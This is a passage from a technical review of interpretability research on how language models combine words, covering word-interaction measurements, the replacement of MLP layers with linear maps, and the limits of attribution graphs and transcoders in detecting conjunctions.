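Shared interactions also tend to involve fewer words. Chen, Lou and colleagues already saw this when comparing LLaMA with OPT-1.3B, and their analysis of noise gives one reason. The formula for I(S) adds and subtracts 2^|S| scores, so the errors in those scores accumulate. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of σ, the error in the interaction has a standard deviation of 2σ for a pair of words and 32σ for ten. The measured high-order interactions of two models would therefore differ even if the models behaved almost identically. Errors would also have made the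 high-order interactions that Ren and colleagues measured look larger, so their near-zero values are more convincing.

High-order interactions are also the least stable within a single model. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions, changing only formatting details such as capital letters and separators. When the answer changed, about half of the salient interactions reversed sign, and fewer than 7 percent kept both their sign and roughly the same strength. Even when the answer stayed the same, most were unstable.

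One of their questions is which animal does not lay eggs. When "Answers" was changed to "ANSWERS" in the prompt, the model switched from the correct answer, dogs, to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. This four-word interaction is close to the conjunction the question requires, so its loss may well be connected to the mistake. But the interaction depends on capital letters elsewhere in the prompt, so it isn't a fixed rule that the model applies to those four words.

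### How well single words predict the output

Counts of interactions depend on a threshold and a fitting method. For our purposes, a better measure is how well an additive formula can explain the model's response to masking words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) measured this on much longer inputs. Its opening example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the predicted sentiment from positive to negative, but methods that give each word its own score rate both "never" and "fails" as positive.

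They used three tasks:

- For sentiment, DistilBERT, a small model trained to classify text, rated film reviews, and they masked words.
- For DROP, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and they masked words of the paragraph.
- For HotpotQA, the same Llama model answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and they masked whole sentences.

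The table shows how much of the variation across random masks each formula explains. Each input was visible half the time. A dash means that the value would have taken too much compute to calculate.

| Task and input length | Single inputs | With pairs | With sets of three | With sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 84% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 68% | 90% | – | – |
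| DROP, 32–63 words | 29% | 53% | – | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 38% | 63% | 77% | 84% |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 45% | 59% | – | – |

These interactions are far larger than those Ma and colleagues found among features in later layers, where single effects usually explained more than 92 percent of the variation. An additive formula would explain 43 percent of the variation in a pure AND of three inputs and 27 percent in an AND of four. So on DROP and HotpotQA, the model's response to masking is about as far from additive as a pure AND of three or four inputs.

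Pairs make up most of the interaction in sentiment, but not in HotpotQA. People can answer every HotpotQA question from at most three sentences. If the model's score were a pure AND of three sentences, single sentences would explain 43 percent of its variance, adding pairs would raise this to 86 percent, and adding sets of three would raise it to 100 percent. The measured figures rise more slowly, so the score must depend on combinations of more sentences than the question requires.

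Kang and colleagues chose these tasks because they require a model to combine inputs, so the results for DROP and HotpotQA probably overstate how much words interact in ordinary text. Sentiment is a less extreme case, but single words still explain only 59 percent for reviews of more than 1,000 words.

For such long inputs, they used SPEX, a search method that looks for important combinations without trying them all. On the longest inputs of each task, it explains 7 to 12 percentage points more than single inputs do. Most of the combinations it finds involve fewer than five inputs. The number it finds falls from 370 for the shortest reviews to 82 for the longest, even though longer reviews have more words to combine. This suggests that the count depends on what the search can detect, which may also be true of other counts of interactions.

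*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with a more efficient method, reports that predictions that include interactions are about 15 to 25 percent more accurate on average than predictions from single-input effects alone. The tests covered the same three tasks plus one with images and captions. The paper also reports that interactions are usually hierarchical. When a set of words is among the strongest interactions, more than 80 percent of the smaller sets made by leaving out one word are also among the strongest.

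A pure AND is perfectly hierarchical by ProxySPEX's measure, even though none of its words has any effect alone. ProxySPEX measures the hierarchy with terms that depend on whether the number of masked words in a set is odd or even, not with the AND terms of Zhang's group. Written in ProxySPEX's terms, a pure AND of three words has a constant, three single-word terms, three pairs and one triple, all of the same size. The hierarchy therefore doesn't show that the words in a combination usually also work alone, which would make pure conjunctions rare.

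### Damaged text and the choice of scale

Text with half its words missing is unlike almost anything in a model's training data, so some of the measured interaction may come from how the model handles gaps rather than how it processes normal sentences. For example, a model might give little weight to "rain" until enough of the sentence is present to make sense, which would look like an interaction between "rain" and many other words. Replacing words with other plausible words, as Google DeepMind's team did with athletes' names, avoids this problem, but the result then depends on which replacements are used.

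The interaction effect also depends on the scale of the score. In the earlier example of Italy's capital, where each input adds 8 to the logit of "Rome", the effect differs greatly between scales.

| Score for "Rome" | Interaction effect |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0 |
| Log-odds | +0.05 |
| Log-probability | −2.6 |
| Probability | +87 percentage points |

Zhang's group uses log-odds, which create almost no false interaction in this case. Kang and colleagues used a logit for sentiment, but for DROP and HotpotQA the average log-probability of the model's original answer. A log-probability can't rise above zero, so once one input has made the answer likely, a second can't add its full effect. Some of the large interactions on these two tasks could come from this limit.

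### The order in which models learn interactions

Models also seem to learn simple interactions first. Rende and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributional Simplicity Bias in the Learning Dynamics of Transformers*, report that transformers learn low-order interactions among words before higher-order ones. Ren and colleagues mention earlier work from Zhang's group in which neural networks learned simple interactions more easily than complex ones.

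If models add higher-order interactions later in training, measurements on small or briefly trained models could understate how much larger models rely on them. According to Lou and colleagues in Zhang's group, however, the later phase of training mainly adds interactions that don't generalise to new data. Neither result shows how strong high-order interactions become by the end of training.

### From words to steps inside the model

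Lou and colleagues mask all the pieces of a word together, so their counts leave out detokenization, which includes some of the most likely conjunctions. They also keep every word outside the chosen ten visible, which can make a conjunction of two words look like the effect of one. If "heavy" always stays visible and "rain" is one of the ten, the pair's interaction of 1.5 is counted as part of the effect of "rain", which rises from 3 to 4.5. In DROP and HotpotQA, the question always stays visible, so a conjunction between the question and a word of the paragraph also counts as a single-word effect.

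Researchers also can't tell from an interaction between words where in the model it arises. An early neuron could respond only to the phrase "heavy rain", and everything after it could be additive. Or the model could keep the two words separate and add up evidence of bad weather until the total passes a threshold in a late layer. Both could produce the same interaction of 1.5. To distinguish them, researchers have to change the model's internal computation, not just its prompt.

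## Replacing MLP layers with linear maps

Researchers can replace an MLP layer with a linear map, Wx + b, where x is the layer's input. Such a map is additive, so the interaction effect between any two features in its input is zero. It can pass on a conjunction that an earlier layer computed, but it can't compute a new one. If the model predicts text much worse after the replacement, the layer's conjunctions or its other nonlinear steps must matter.

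Researchers usually measure this in perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. The loss is minus the natural log of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

### The cost of replacing one layer

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) replaced MLP layers with linear maps in six models with 162 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each layer, Balogh recorded the MLP's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. He used ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights, to find the linear map that best reproduced the outputs. The table shows how much perplexity rose when he replaced a single layer and left the rest of the model unchanged. Layer numbers start at 0.

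| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | layer 8: 1.6% | layer 23: 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | all 36 | layer 5: 0.4% | layer 31: 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | layer 5: 8.6% | layer 2: 118% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | layer 12: 3.1% | layer 6: 29% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | layer 6: 7.4% | layer 2: 32% |
| Pythia-2.8B | all 32 | layer 10: 1.9% | layer 0: 513% |

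Many layers can be replaced with little harm to performance. Replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium worsens performance by 1.6 to 2.5 percent, and replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 of Pythia-2.8B worsens it by less than 4 percent. These figures may be a little too high, because 10,000 tokens aren't many for fitting such large maps. In Pythia-2.8B, each output of the map has 2,560 weights, so by the standard formula for regression error, the squared error should be about a third larger than it would be with unlimited data.

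The layers that do the most harm when replaced tend to be few, but they differ from model to model. Balogh writes that replacing the first layer is catastrophic and replacing the last is fairly harmful, and that this pattern "replicates exactly across model sizes", but his own results contradict this. He didn't test layer 0 of GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-2 Large, replacing layer 0 worsens performance by only 1.8 percent, and the most harmful layer to replace isn't the last. In the three smaller Pythia models, the worst of the tested layers was layer 2 or layer 6.

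Replacing the layer 0 MLP of Pythia-2.8B with a linear map degrades the model more than any other replacement, but this result is not evidence about combining words. In Pythia, each MLP reads the same input as its layer's attention, whereas in GPT-2 it comes after attention. Pythia's first MLP therefore receives only the current token's embedding, with no information from other tokens, so any conjunctions it computes must be between properties of that one token. It works like a second embedding table, which a linear map evidently can't reproduce.

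### Which positions need the nonlinear layer

The increase in loss also varies widely across positions in the text. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, using the linear map raised the loss by 0.003 at the median position, which lowers the probability of the correct token by 0.3 percent. At the 95th percentile, the loss rose by 0.45, which lowers that probability by 36 percent.

The worst 5 percent of positions therefore add at least 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225 to the average loss. Replacing this layer raises perplexity by 1.6 to 2.5 percent, which is an increase of 0.016 to 0.025 in average loss, so these positions account for nearly all of the increase. At the other positions, increases and decreases in loss roughly cancel.

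This is only weak evidence that conjunctions matter a lot in a few places and little elsewhere, because almost any error in a layer's output will hurt some predictions much more than others. A good control would be to add random errors of the same size to the layer's output and check whether the harm is spread more evenly across predictions.

Balogh also trained a gate, a logistic regression on the MLP's input, to choose between the linear map and the full MLP at each position. In the GPT-2 models, the gates could send 25 to 56 percent of positions to the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1 percent. Choosing positions at random could also keep the increase this small. If replacing a layer everywhere raises perplexity by 2 percent, replacing it at a random 40 percent of positions should raise it by about 0.8 percent.

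The results for layer 0 show that the gates do better than random choice. The last column is an estimate based on how much replacing the whole layer hurts performance.

| Model | Cost of replacing the whole layer | Positions sent to the linear map | Cost with the gate | Expected cost with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 1.8% | 54% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 16.9% | 18% | 1.6% | 2.9% |
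| Pythia-410M | 9.5% | 35% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1B | 27.1% | 8% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

Still, a gate can't predict very well which positions need the full MLP. In GPT-2 Medium, its AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.61, not far above chance.

Balogh concludes that the need for nonlinearity depends on the context, not the token. To test this, he split the MLP's input into the token's embedding and the context, meaning everything that earlier steps had added to the embedding. In the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, a gate given only the context scored 0.605, almost as high as a gate given the full input (0.609), while a gate given only the embedding scored 0.567. At layer 12, though, the context gate (0.575) and the embedding gate (0.568) scored almost the same.

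He also listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the full MLP at layer 12, because the linear map raised their loss by more than 0.05 on average. He could retest 149 of them in other Wikipedia articles. Only 47 still met this criterion, and the linear map did better than the MLP for 40 others. Many tokens were probably on the list by chance, because a token could be listed with as few as ten occurrences, and an average over ten losses has a standard error of at least 0.03.

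Context probably matters, as it would if the layer combined the current token with information from earlier tokens. But these tests don't show that the current token is irrelevant.

Balogh's *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) examines the last layer of GPT-2 small, where seven neurons are active on most tokens. Removing the layer's output raised perplexity by 43 percent at positions where none of the seven was active and by 10 percent where all were. But the first group contains only 2 percent of positions and accounts for only about 5 percent of the total increase in loss. About 40 percent of the increase comes from positions where six or seven were active. The layer's benefit is therefore spread across many positions, although removing the layer also removes any benefit a linear map could have provided.

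Balogh describes the layer's behaviour with conjunctions of neurons, such as "if neuron 2821 is active and seven others are not". The on/off states of eight neurons predict with 79 percent accuracy whether a position is in the quarter where the layer is most nonlinear, but always answering "no" would be right 75 percent of the time. The seven-neuron pattern also didn't appear in GPT-2 Medium or Large. *Darkness Visible* (2026), a follow-up on the same layer, interprets 27 of its neurons in this way and leaves about 3,040 unexplained.

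### Replacing several layers

Replacing one layer at a time greatly understates how much the layers' nonlinear steps matter together. When Balogh replaced layers 4 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium together, perplexity rose by 246 percent. The increases from replacing each layer alone would compound to only 21 to 34 percent. One likely reason is that the remaining layers can make up for one replaced MLP but not for twelve. Errors also build up, because each linear map receives inputs that the earlier maps have distorted.

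A little fine-tuning after each replacement recovers some of the lost performance. With it, five middle layers could be made linear without increasing perplexity, but making seven linear increased perplexity by 13 percent, and making twelve linear increased it by 72 percent.

Balogh goes further and argues that the nonlinear MLPs in some middle layers were "actively harmful". After longer fine-tuning, a model with four linear layers had a perplexity 13.5 percent below the original's. But the same amount of fine-tuning without any linear layers lowered perplexity by 14.8 percent, so making the layers fully linear didn't help. A version with gates lowered perplexity by 17.3 percent, but it kept the nonlinear MLPs and only used them less.

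The evidence for larger models is less direct, because researchers have mostly replaced layers to make models smaller or faster. In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025) replaced consecutive whole layers, including their attention, with one linear map. At 25 percent compression, Llama 2 7B kept 92.5 percent of its average score on ten benchmarks without retraining. They chose the layers that changed the residual stream least, so replacing other layers would probably have lowered the score more.

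The effect also varied widely between benchmarks. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 46.8 to 46.4 percent, while the score on a test of choosing Chinese idioms fell from 41.6 to 25.2 percent. Idioms are a natural place to look for conjunctions because their meaning often doesn't follow from their parts, but this is a single result in a language that Llama 2 doesn't handle well. On another benchmark, with three possible answers, the original model scored 33 percent, about the same as guessing, so it had no measurable ability to lose.

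In *Puzzle*, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) searched for a faster version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their search could shrink each MLP layer, replace it with a linear map or remove it, and could also simplify attention. The resulting model has 51 billion parameters and kept 98.4 percent of the original's accuracy after training on 45 billion more tokens. Large models clearly have spare capacity, but the extra training lets the remaining layers take over lost computations, so the result doesn't show that the original layers computed few conjunctions.

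### A close fit can still be a bad replacement

*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely a linear map fits whole layers of several model families, without looking at predictions. It found nearly perfect linearity, with a score of 0.99 out of 1.

Most of this linearity comes from the residual stream, which carries the input forward unchanged. Suppose a layer adds a vector one tenth as long as its input and at right angles to it. A map that copies the input then scores 0.99, even if everything the layer adds is nonlinear. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their scores fall considerably when they subtract the input. They also found a few tokens with unusually large nonlinear effects. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* warns against calling a model linear just because its layers add their outputs to the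 stream.

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, avoided this problem by fitting only the MLP's own output, for every layer of three small models. In GPT-2 small, the best linear map explains 99.6 percent of the variance at layer 2 but only 22 percent at layer 8. Pythia-160M has the same size and activation function, but its linearity varies across layers in a very different way, so the architecture alone doesn't determine how linear a layer is. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) found that linear maps explained 40 to 70 percent of the variance in BERT.

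A linear map that fits an MLP layer well can still make the model's predictions much worse. In a small Llama-type model, the map for layer 0 explains 96 percent of the variance, but using it raises perplexity by 76 points, from about 41. In GPT-2 small, the map for layer 0 explains only 79 percent of the variance but raises perplexity by just 2.6 points. One reason is that a single direction can dominate the variance. At layer 2 of GPT-2 small, the map explains 99.6 percent of the variance overall but only 16 percent of the variance of the median output.

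Whipp then tested whether pairwise products could account for what the linear map missed. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then a AND b is their product, so if a few conjunctions were dominant, they should show up in this test. He added a term with 16 products, each of two weighted sums of the inputs. This explained less than one additional percentage point of the variance in the median layer, but it made a large difference to the predictions in some early layers.

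| Layer | Variance the linear map explains | Rise in perplexity, linear map | Rise in perplexity, with products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-type model, layer 0 | 96% | 76 | 43 |
| Llama-type model, layer 3 | 98% | 40 | 12 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 1 | 45% | 63 | 33 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 2 | 66% | 56 | 27 |

A small number of products therefore accounts for much of the computation in these layers, which fits the evidence that early layers assemble words from their pieces. But a product can be the square of a single feature, so it need not be a conjunction of two features.

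The small gains elsewhere don't rule out conjunctions either, because 16 products can't reproduce thousands of separate ANDs. More flexible formulas didn't do much better, though. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* fitted polynomials of degree up to seven to the nonlinear part of two layers of GPT-2 small. The polynomials explained at most 6 percent of the variance in one layer and 26 percent in the other. However, the paper first reduced the input to its 50 strongest directions, which may have removed the features that rare conjunctions need.

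### Conjunctions that the average hides

Average perplexity is a poor measure of knowledge that a model rarely needs. Suppose a conjunction matters once in 10,000 tokens, and removing it lowers the probability of the correct token from 90 percent to 1 percent. The loss at that token rises by 4.5 nats, but perplexity rises by only 0.045 percent.

A layer can do a lot of conjunctive work and still be replaced with little loss in performance. Pythia-2.8B, the model in which Google DeepMind's team studied athletes' names, seems to be an example. Its MLP layers 2 to 6 make first names and surnames interact strongly, but with Balogh's gates, replacing layer 2, 4, 5 or 6 worsens performance by only 1 to 5 percent, and replacing layer 3 doesn't worsen it at all. The gates may have kept the full MLP for many names, and ordinary text also rarely requires the model to name an athlete's sport.

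A linear map can also approximate a conjunction whose inputs nearly always occur together. If "Angeles" almost always follows "Los", a feature for "Angeles" gives nearly the same result as an AND of the two words. The replacement then barely reduces performance on ordinary text, even if the original neuron computes the AND.

Replacing an MLP layer with a linear map can also make predictions worse for reasons unrelated to conjunctions. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(a − 0.2) has only one input, but its threshold might filter out weak interference from other features in superposition. A linear map would let that interference through, which could make the predictions worse.

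When only the MLPs are replaced, attention can still multiply features, and models can learn to rely on this. In *AERO*, Jha and Reagen (2024) trained GPT-2-sized models on program code with linear MLP layers from the start. Perplexity was 26 percent higher than in an ordinary model. In another version, they also removed the normalisation steps, leaving the softmax in attention as the only nonlinearity, and added a training penalty to keep attention from becoming too diffuse or too concentrated. Its perplexity was 3.21, 19 percent higher than the ordinary model's 2.69. How much replacing the MLPs harms a trained model therefore depends on where that model learned to compute its conjunctions, as well as on how many the text requires.

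## What conjunctions do to linear accounts of circuits

Attribution graphs are linear in a narrower sense than a model whose MLP layers are linear maps. They keep the nonlinear steps, but hold most of them fixed at the values they had on one prompt. Conjunctions therefore limit what we can conclude from the sums in a graph, without making those sums wrong.

### What is linear in an attribution graph

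Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. When they replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model with the transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's only about half the time. So for each graph, they add error terms equal to what the transcoder misses on that prompt. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators.

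Between one feature's output and the next feature's input, the model then only multiplies by constants and adds. Each edge has a weight that multiplies the source feature's activation. This weight is the sum of the contributions from every path between the two features through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature therefore sum exactly to its input. This would be true even if every feature were a conjunction, because the threshold is applied after the sum.

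The features use JumpReLU, which returns its input unchanged above a threshold and zero below it. Suppose source A contributes 3 to a feature's input and source B contributes 1, so the input and activation are both 4.

| Source | Edge | Activation lost on removal, threshold 0.5 | Activation lost on removal, threshold 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The edges are the same at both thresholds, but they predict the effect of removing each source only when the threshold is low. When it is high, the feature is an AND, and removing either source turns it off completely. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier graph of this kind and points out the same limit. The direct effect of one active feature on the next is linear, but effects over several steps need not be, because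 any feature in between can switch off.

Removing a source also changes the quantities the graph holds fixed. Suppose the residual stream is the sum of two perpendicular contributions with lengths 3 and 4, so its length is 5. Normalisation divides by that length, so a feature that reads only the first contribution receives 3/5 = 0.6. If we remove the second contribution, the length falls to 3 and the feature receives 1. The graph has no edge from the second contribution to this feature, yet removing that contribution raises the feature's input by two thirds.

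### What the edges leave out

In the high-threshold case, A seems three times as important as B, although the feature needs both. If their edges were equal, A and B would each seem to contribute half, which is no more accurate. The edges alone don't show which sources are necessary, but a researcher who has the transcoder can find out by checking, for each source, whether the other edges still add up to more than the threshold.

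A graph also leaves out inactive features, even if their inactivity explains the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that the names of well-known people suppress. These features are off for a question about Michael Jordan, so they don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Such features compute "A and not B", where A is the presence of a question and B is a familiar name, so the usual graph shows them only when B is absent.

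Freezing attention hides more of the computation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word and not another. That depends on a match between a feature at the current token and one at the earlier position, which is a product of the two. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II traces the answer "B" back to the letter "B" in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this makes their graphs "essentially useless".

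The edges may also fail to carry over to other prompts. A conjunctive feature will be off when one of its inputs is missing, even if its main contributor is active and nothing suppresses it. Ge and colleagues are fairly optimistic about edges carrying over because the weight between two transcoder features in the residual stream is the same for every input. They largely expect a feature to be active again on a new prompt if its main contributor is active, unless something new suppresses it, which is wrong for conjunctions.

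Even a very large weight between two features has no effect if the features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features that are active on addition problems and examined their connections on about 150 million tokens. A significant share of the strongest one in a million weights connected features that were never active together.

Experiments across prompts also give mixed results:

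- Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same SAE feature in many contexts and recorded how the logits changed. Few features had one consistent effect.
- *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced circuits for rating tasks in two models, then reworded the prompts and traced them again. The overlap in components stayed above 45 percent, but specific connections changed.
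- *Query Circuits* (2025) compared circuits of 500 connections for different wordings of one question with a circuit averaged over 1,000 questions. All of them shared 66 connections.

The circuits in the last two studies join whole components, not transcoder features, and their connections can change for reasons other than conjunctions. Still, these studies give little reason to treat the edges from one prompt as general rules. In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at several laboratories call attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

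### Testing the graphs by perturbation

Defenders of attribution graphs can accept much of this, because a graph is only meant to describe one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare a graph to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it further away. They could measure how far from the original prompt a graph stays accurate.

In one test, researchers removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how later features changed. The influence of one feature on another, summed over all paths in the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the size of the measured change. The graphs therefore rank influences fairly well, at least over the few layers this test covers.

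They also made the same change in the real model and in the frozen model behind the graph, and compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 have an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the graph's effect probably has about the right size at this layer, with most of the error in its direction. The errors compound in later layers. After several layers, the directions still partly agree, but the sizes can be very wrong, and more so with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause.

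The tests are also easier to pass than they seem. They keep attention fixed in the real model too, so they can't reveal conjunctions that work through attention. Ameisen and colleagues add that experiments on direct edges are "nearly forced" to confirm the graph, because the intervention sends the change along the same linear path the edge describes. Only the indirect effects really test the graph. In their case studies, they often had to push features to negative values to change the output, and they usually reported the range of layers where the effect was strongest.

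*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compared the effects predicted by graph edges with the effects of interventions in 300 conversations. For the 40 strongest edges in each graph, the predicted direction was almost always right. But the paper measured the target feature's input before the threshold was applied, where an AND can't be distinguished from a sum. The predicted and measured sizes of the effects also agreed substantially, though less so in longer conversations. This decline is consistent with a buildup of effects that a linear approximation omits.

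A feature's indirect effects, through other features, can matter more than its direct effect on the output. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Qwen3 models complete sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". Strengthening the features for "accountant" made models that had wrongly preferred "a" much more likely to write "an". When the researchers froze all other features, so that only the direct effect remained, the same intervention hurt as often as it helped. Most of the benefit therefore passes through intermediate features, each with its own threshold.

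### Moving the conjunction into a feature

A more ambitious defence of linear accounts is that good features, such as the one for "6 + 9", already represent the conjunctions, so only additive steps remain after them. This fits the measurements by Ma and colleagues, who found that the separate effects of features explained most of the variation in later layers, leaving low residuals.

But the activation of the "6 + 9" feature still contains the conjunction. A chain of additive steps is itself additive, so if the output depends on a combination of two tokens, at least one step between the tokens and the output must be non-additive. The choice of features only determines where in the graph that step occurs. That choice can still simplify the analysis, because a researcher who knows that a feature means "6 + 9" can treat everything after it as a sum. This requires the model itself, and not just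 the transcoder, to compute that feature.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides evidence on both sides. The study looked for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6 percent of the phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase in the text that activated the feature most. For single neurons, the figure was close to zero in ordinary models and 20.1 percent in Gemma 4 26B, which has many more neurons because it is a mixture-of-experts model.

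The MLP may still detect these phrases despite this result. The neuron for "prime factors" that responds most strongly to pieces of German words would fail the same test, and several neurons can together identify a phrase that none identifies alone. A better test compares how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. The Jacobian is a table of these responses, with one entry for each pair of input and output. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Features that closely match a single neuron accounted for all of this similarity, and the other features by themselves reached about 0.05.

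Most features also failed to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random start. In a transcoder with a million features, about 22,000 reappeared, and nearly half of those matched a neuron. The researchers are unsure whether the model represents the phrases that only the transcoder detects.

Some of the clearest conjunctions in the literature, those found in addition, could also come partly from the transcoder. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues observe that transcoders can "shatter" a smooth structure into many separate features. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, while the graphs show a table of digit pairs. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the features that matter most for addition in Llama-3.1-8B match single neurons and respond to similar pairs of numbers. Removing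 these features' contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent, so the model itself seems to supply much of the pattern.

### A transcoder that invents a conjunction

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can match a model's outputs with a conjunction that the model doesn't compute. The model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

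yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each output of this model depends on one input, so it computes no conjunctions of inputs. Olah trained a transcoder on the model with a penalty on the number of active features. On random inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly the right features, two for each number.

He then made one input appear repeatedly in the training data: p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The correct method needs three active features for p, one for each 1. The transcoder can lower its penalty by using a single feature that recognises p as a whole and outputs all three values. With convenient numbers, this feature computes

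p × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

The part after the multiplication sign is the standard AND of three inputs. It equals 1 on p, so the output is correct. The transcoder learned a feature of this form when p made up 5 percent of the data, and the ordinary features for the three inputs shifted so that they no longer responded to p.

The mistake shows up when the input changes slightly. If x₁ rises by 0.1 from its value in p, the model raises only y₁, but the invented feature raises y₁, y₂ and y₃ by 0.1 each. The model's Jacobian for these three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, whereas the feature's has ones everywhere. An attribution graph would correctly show that all three inputs contribute to the feature, but wrongly suggest that y₁ depends on x₂ and x₃.

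More repetition and a stronger sparsity penalty make the feature more likely. Both are common in practice, because text is full of repeated phrases and transcoders need few active features to be readable. Language models probably memorise some phrases too, and for those the feature would be correct. Its activations alone don't show whether the model has memorised the phrase.

Olah added a second penalty for differences between the two Jacobians. This removed the invented feature, but the features for the three inputs were still slightly off. He doesn't expect the Jacobians to match perfectly in real models. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the true Jacobian includes responses for those other features, and a good transcoder should leave them out. This harmless difference could explain part of the low similarity that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured. Olah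 describes his study as very preliminary.

### A transcoder that skips a step

Cross-layer transcoders can also make a circuit look shallower than it is. To test this, researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, so that they knew its true circuit. The network takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

It does this in two layers:

1. Two neurons compare a and b. One of them computes ReLU(a − b − 1), which is 1 if a = 1 and b = −1 and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same with a and b swapped. Another two neurons compare c and d in the same way.
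2. One neuron adds up these four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. It outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but when the penalty for using many features was high enough, it used only eight, all in the first layer. Four of them each activated for one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, such as a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The other four each detected a pair of equal values.

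A graph from this transcoder would show the final answer as a sum of contributions from first-layer features, with no second step. But in the real network the second neuron depends on the first layer's results, and cutting the connection between the layers stops the network from computing the answer. The transcoder has replaced a conjunction of two intermediate results with several larger conjunctions of the original inputs. Anyone counting conjunctions in its features would get their number and size wrong. A transcoder trained separately on each layer found the correct second step.

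The penalty for active features explains the shortcut, because an active feature can write to more layers with little added penalty. The penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output weights taken together, so writing equally strongly to four layers incurs about √4 = 2 times the penalty of writing to one. Four separate features would incur four times the penalty.

It is harder to tell how often this happens in language models, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, the same researchers found that a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Single-layer transcoders trained on the same data did not have this imbalance. In Gemma-2-2B, the two kinds of transcoder led to different accounts of how the model continues the MIT software licence with "sell". Single-layer transcoders had features for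 lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling". In an invented licence, suppressing them shifted the prediction towards forms such as "publishing" and "printing". The researchers found no equivalent features in the cross-layer transcoder, so under that transcoder the continuation looked like pure memorisation.

Shabalin and Piotrowski add that, in two cross-layer transcoders, features that write more to later layers look less like any single neuron. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. On a prompt about Copenhagen, their cross-layer transcoder collapsed a seven-step path into first-layer features and hid a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other. They still prefer the cross-layer transcoder because its graphs are shorter and rely less on error terms.

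### Tracing attention back to pairs of features

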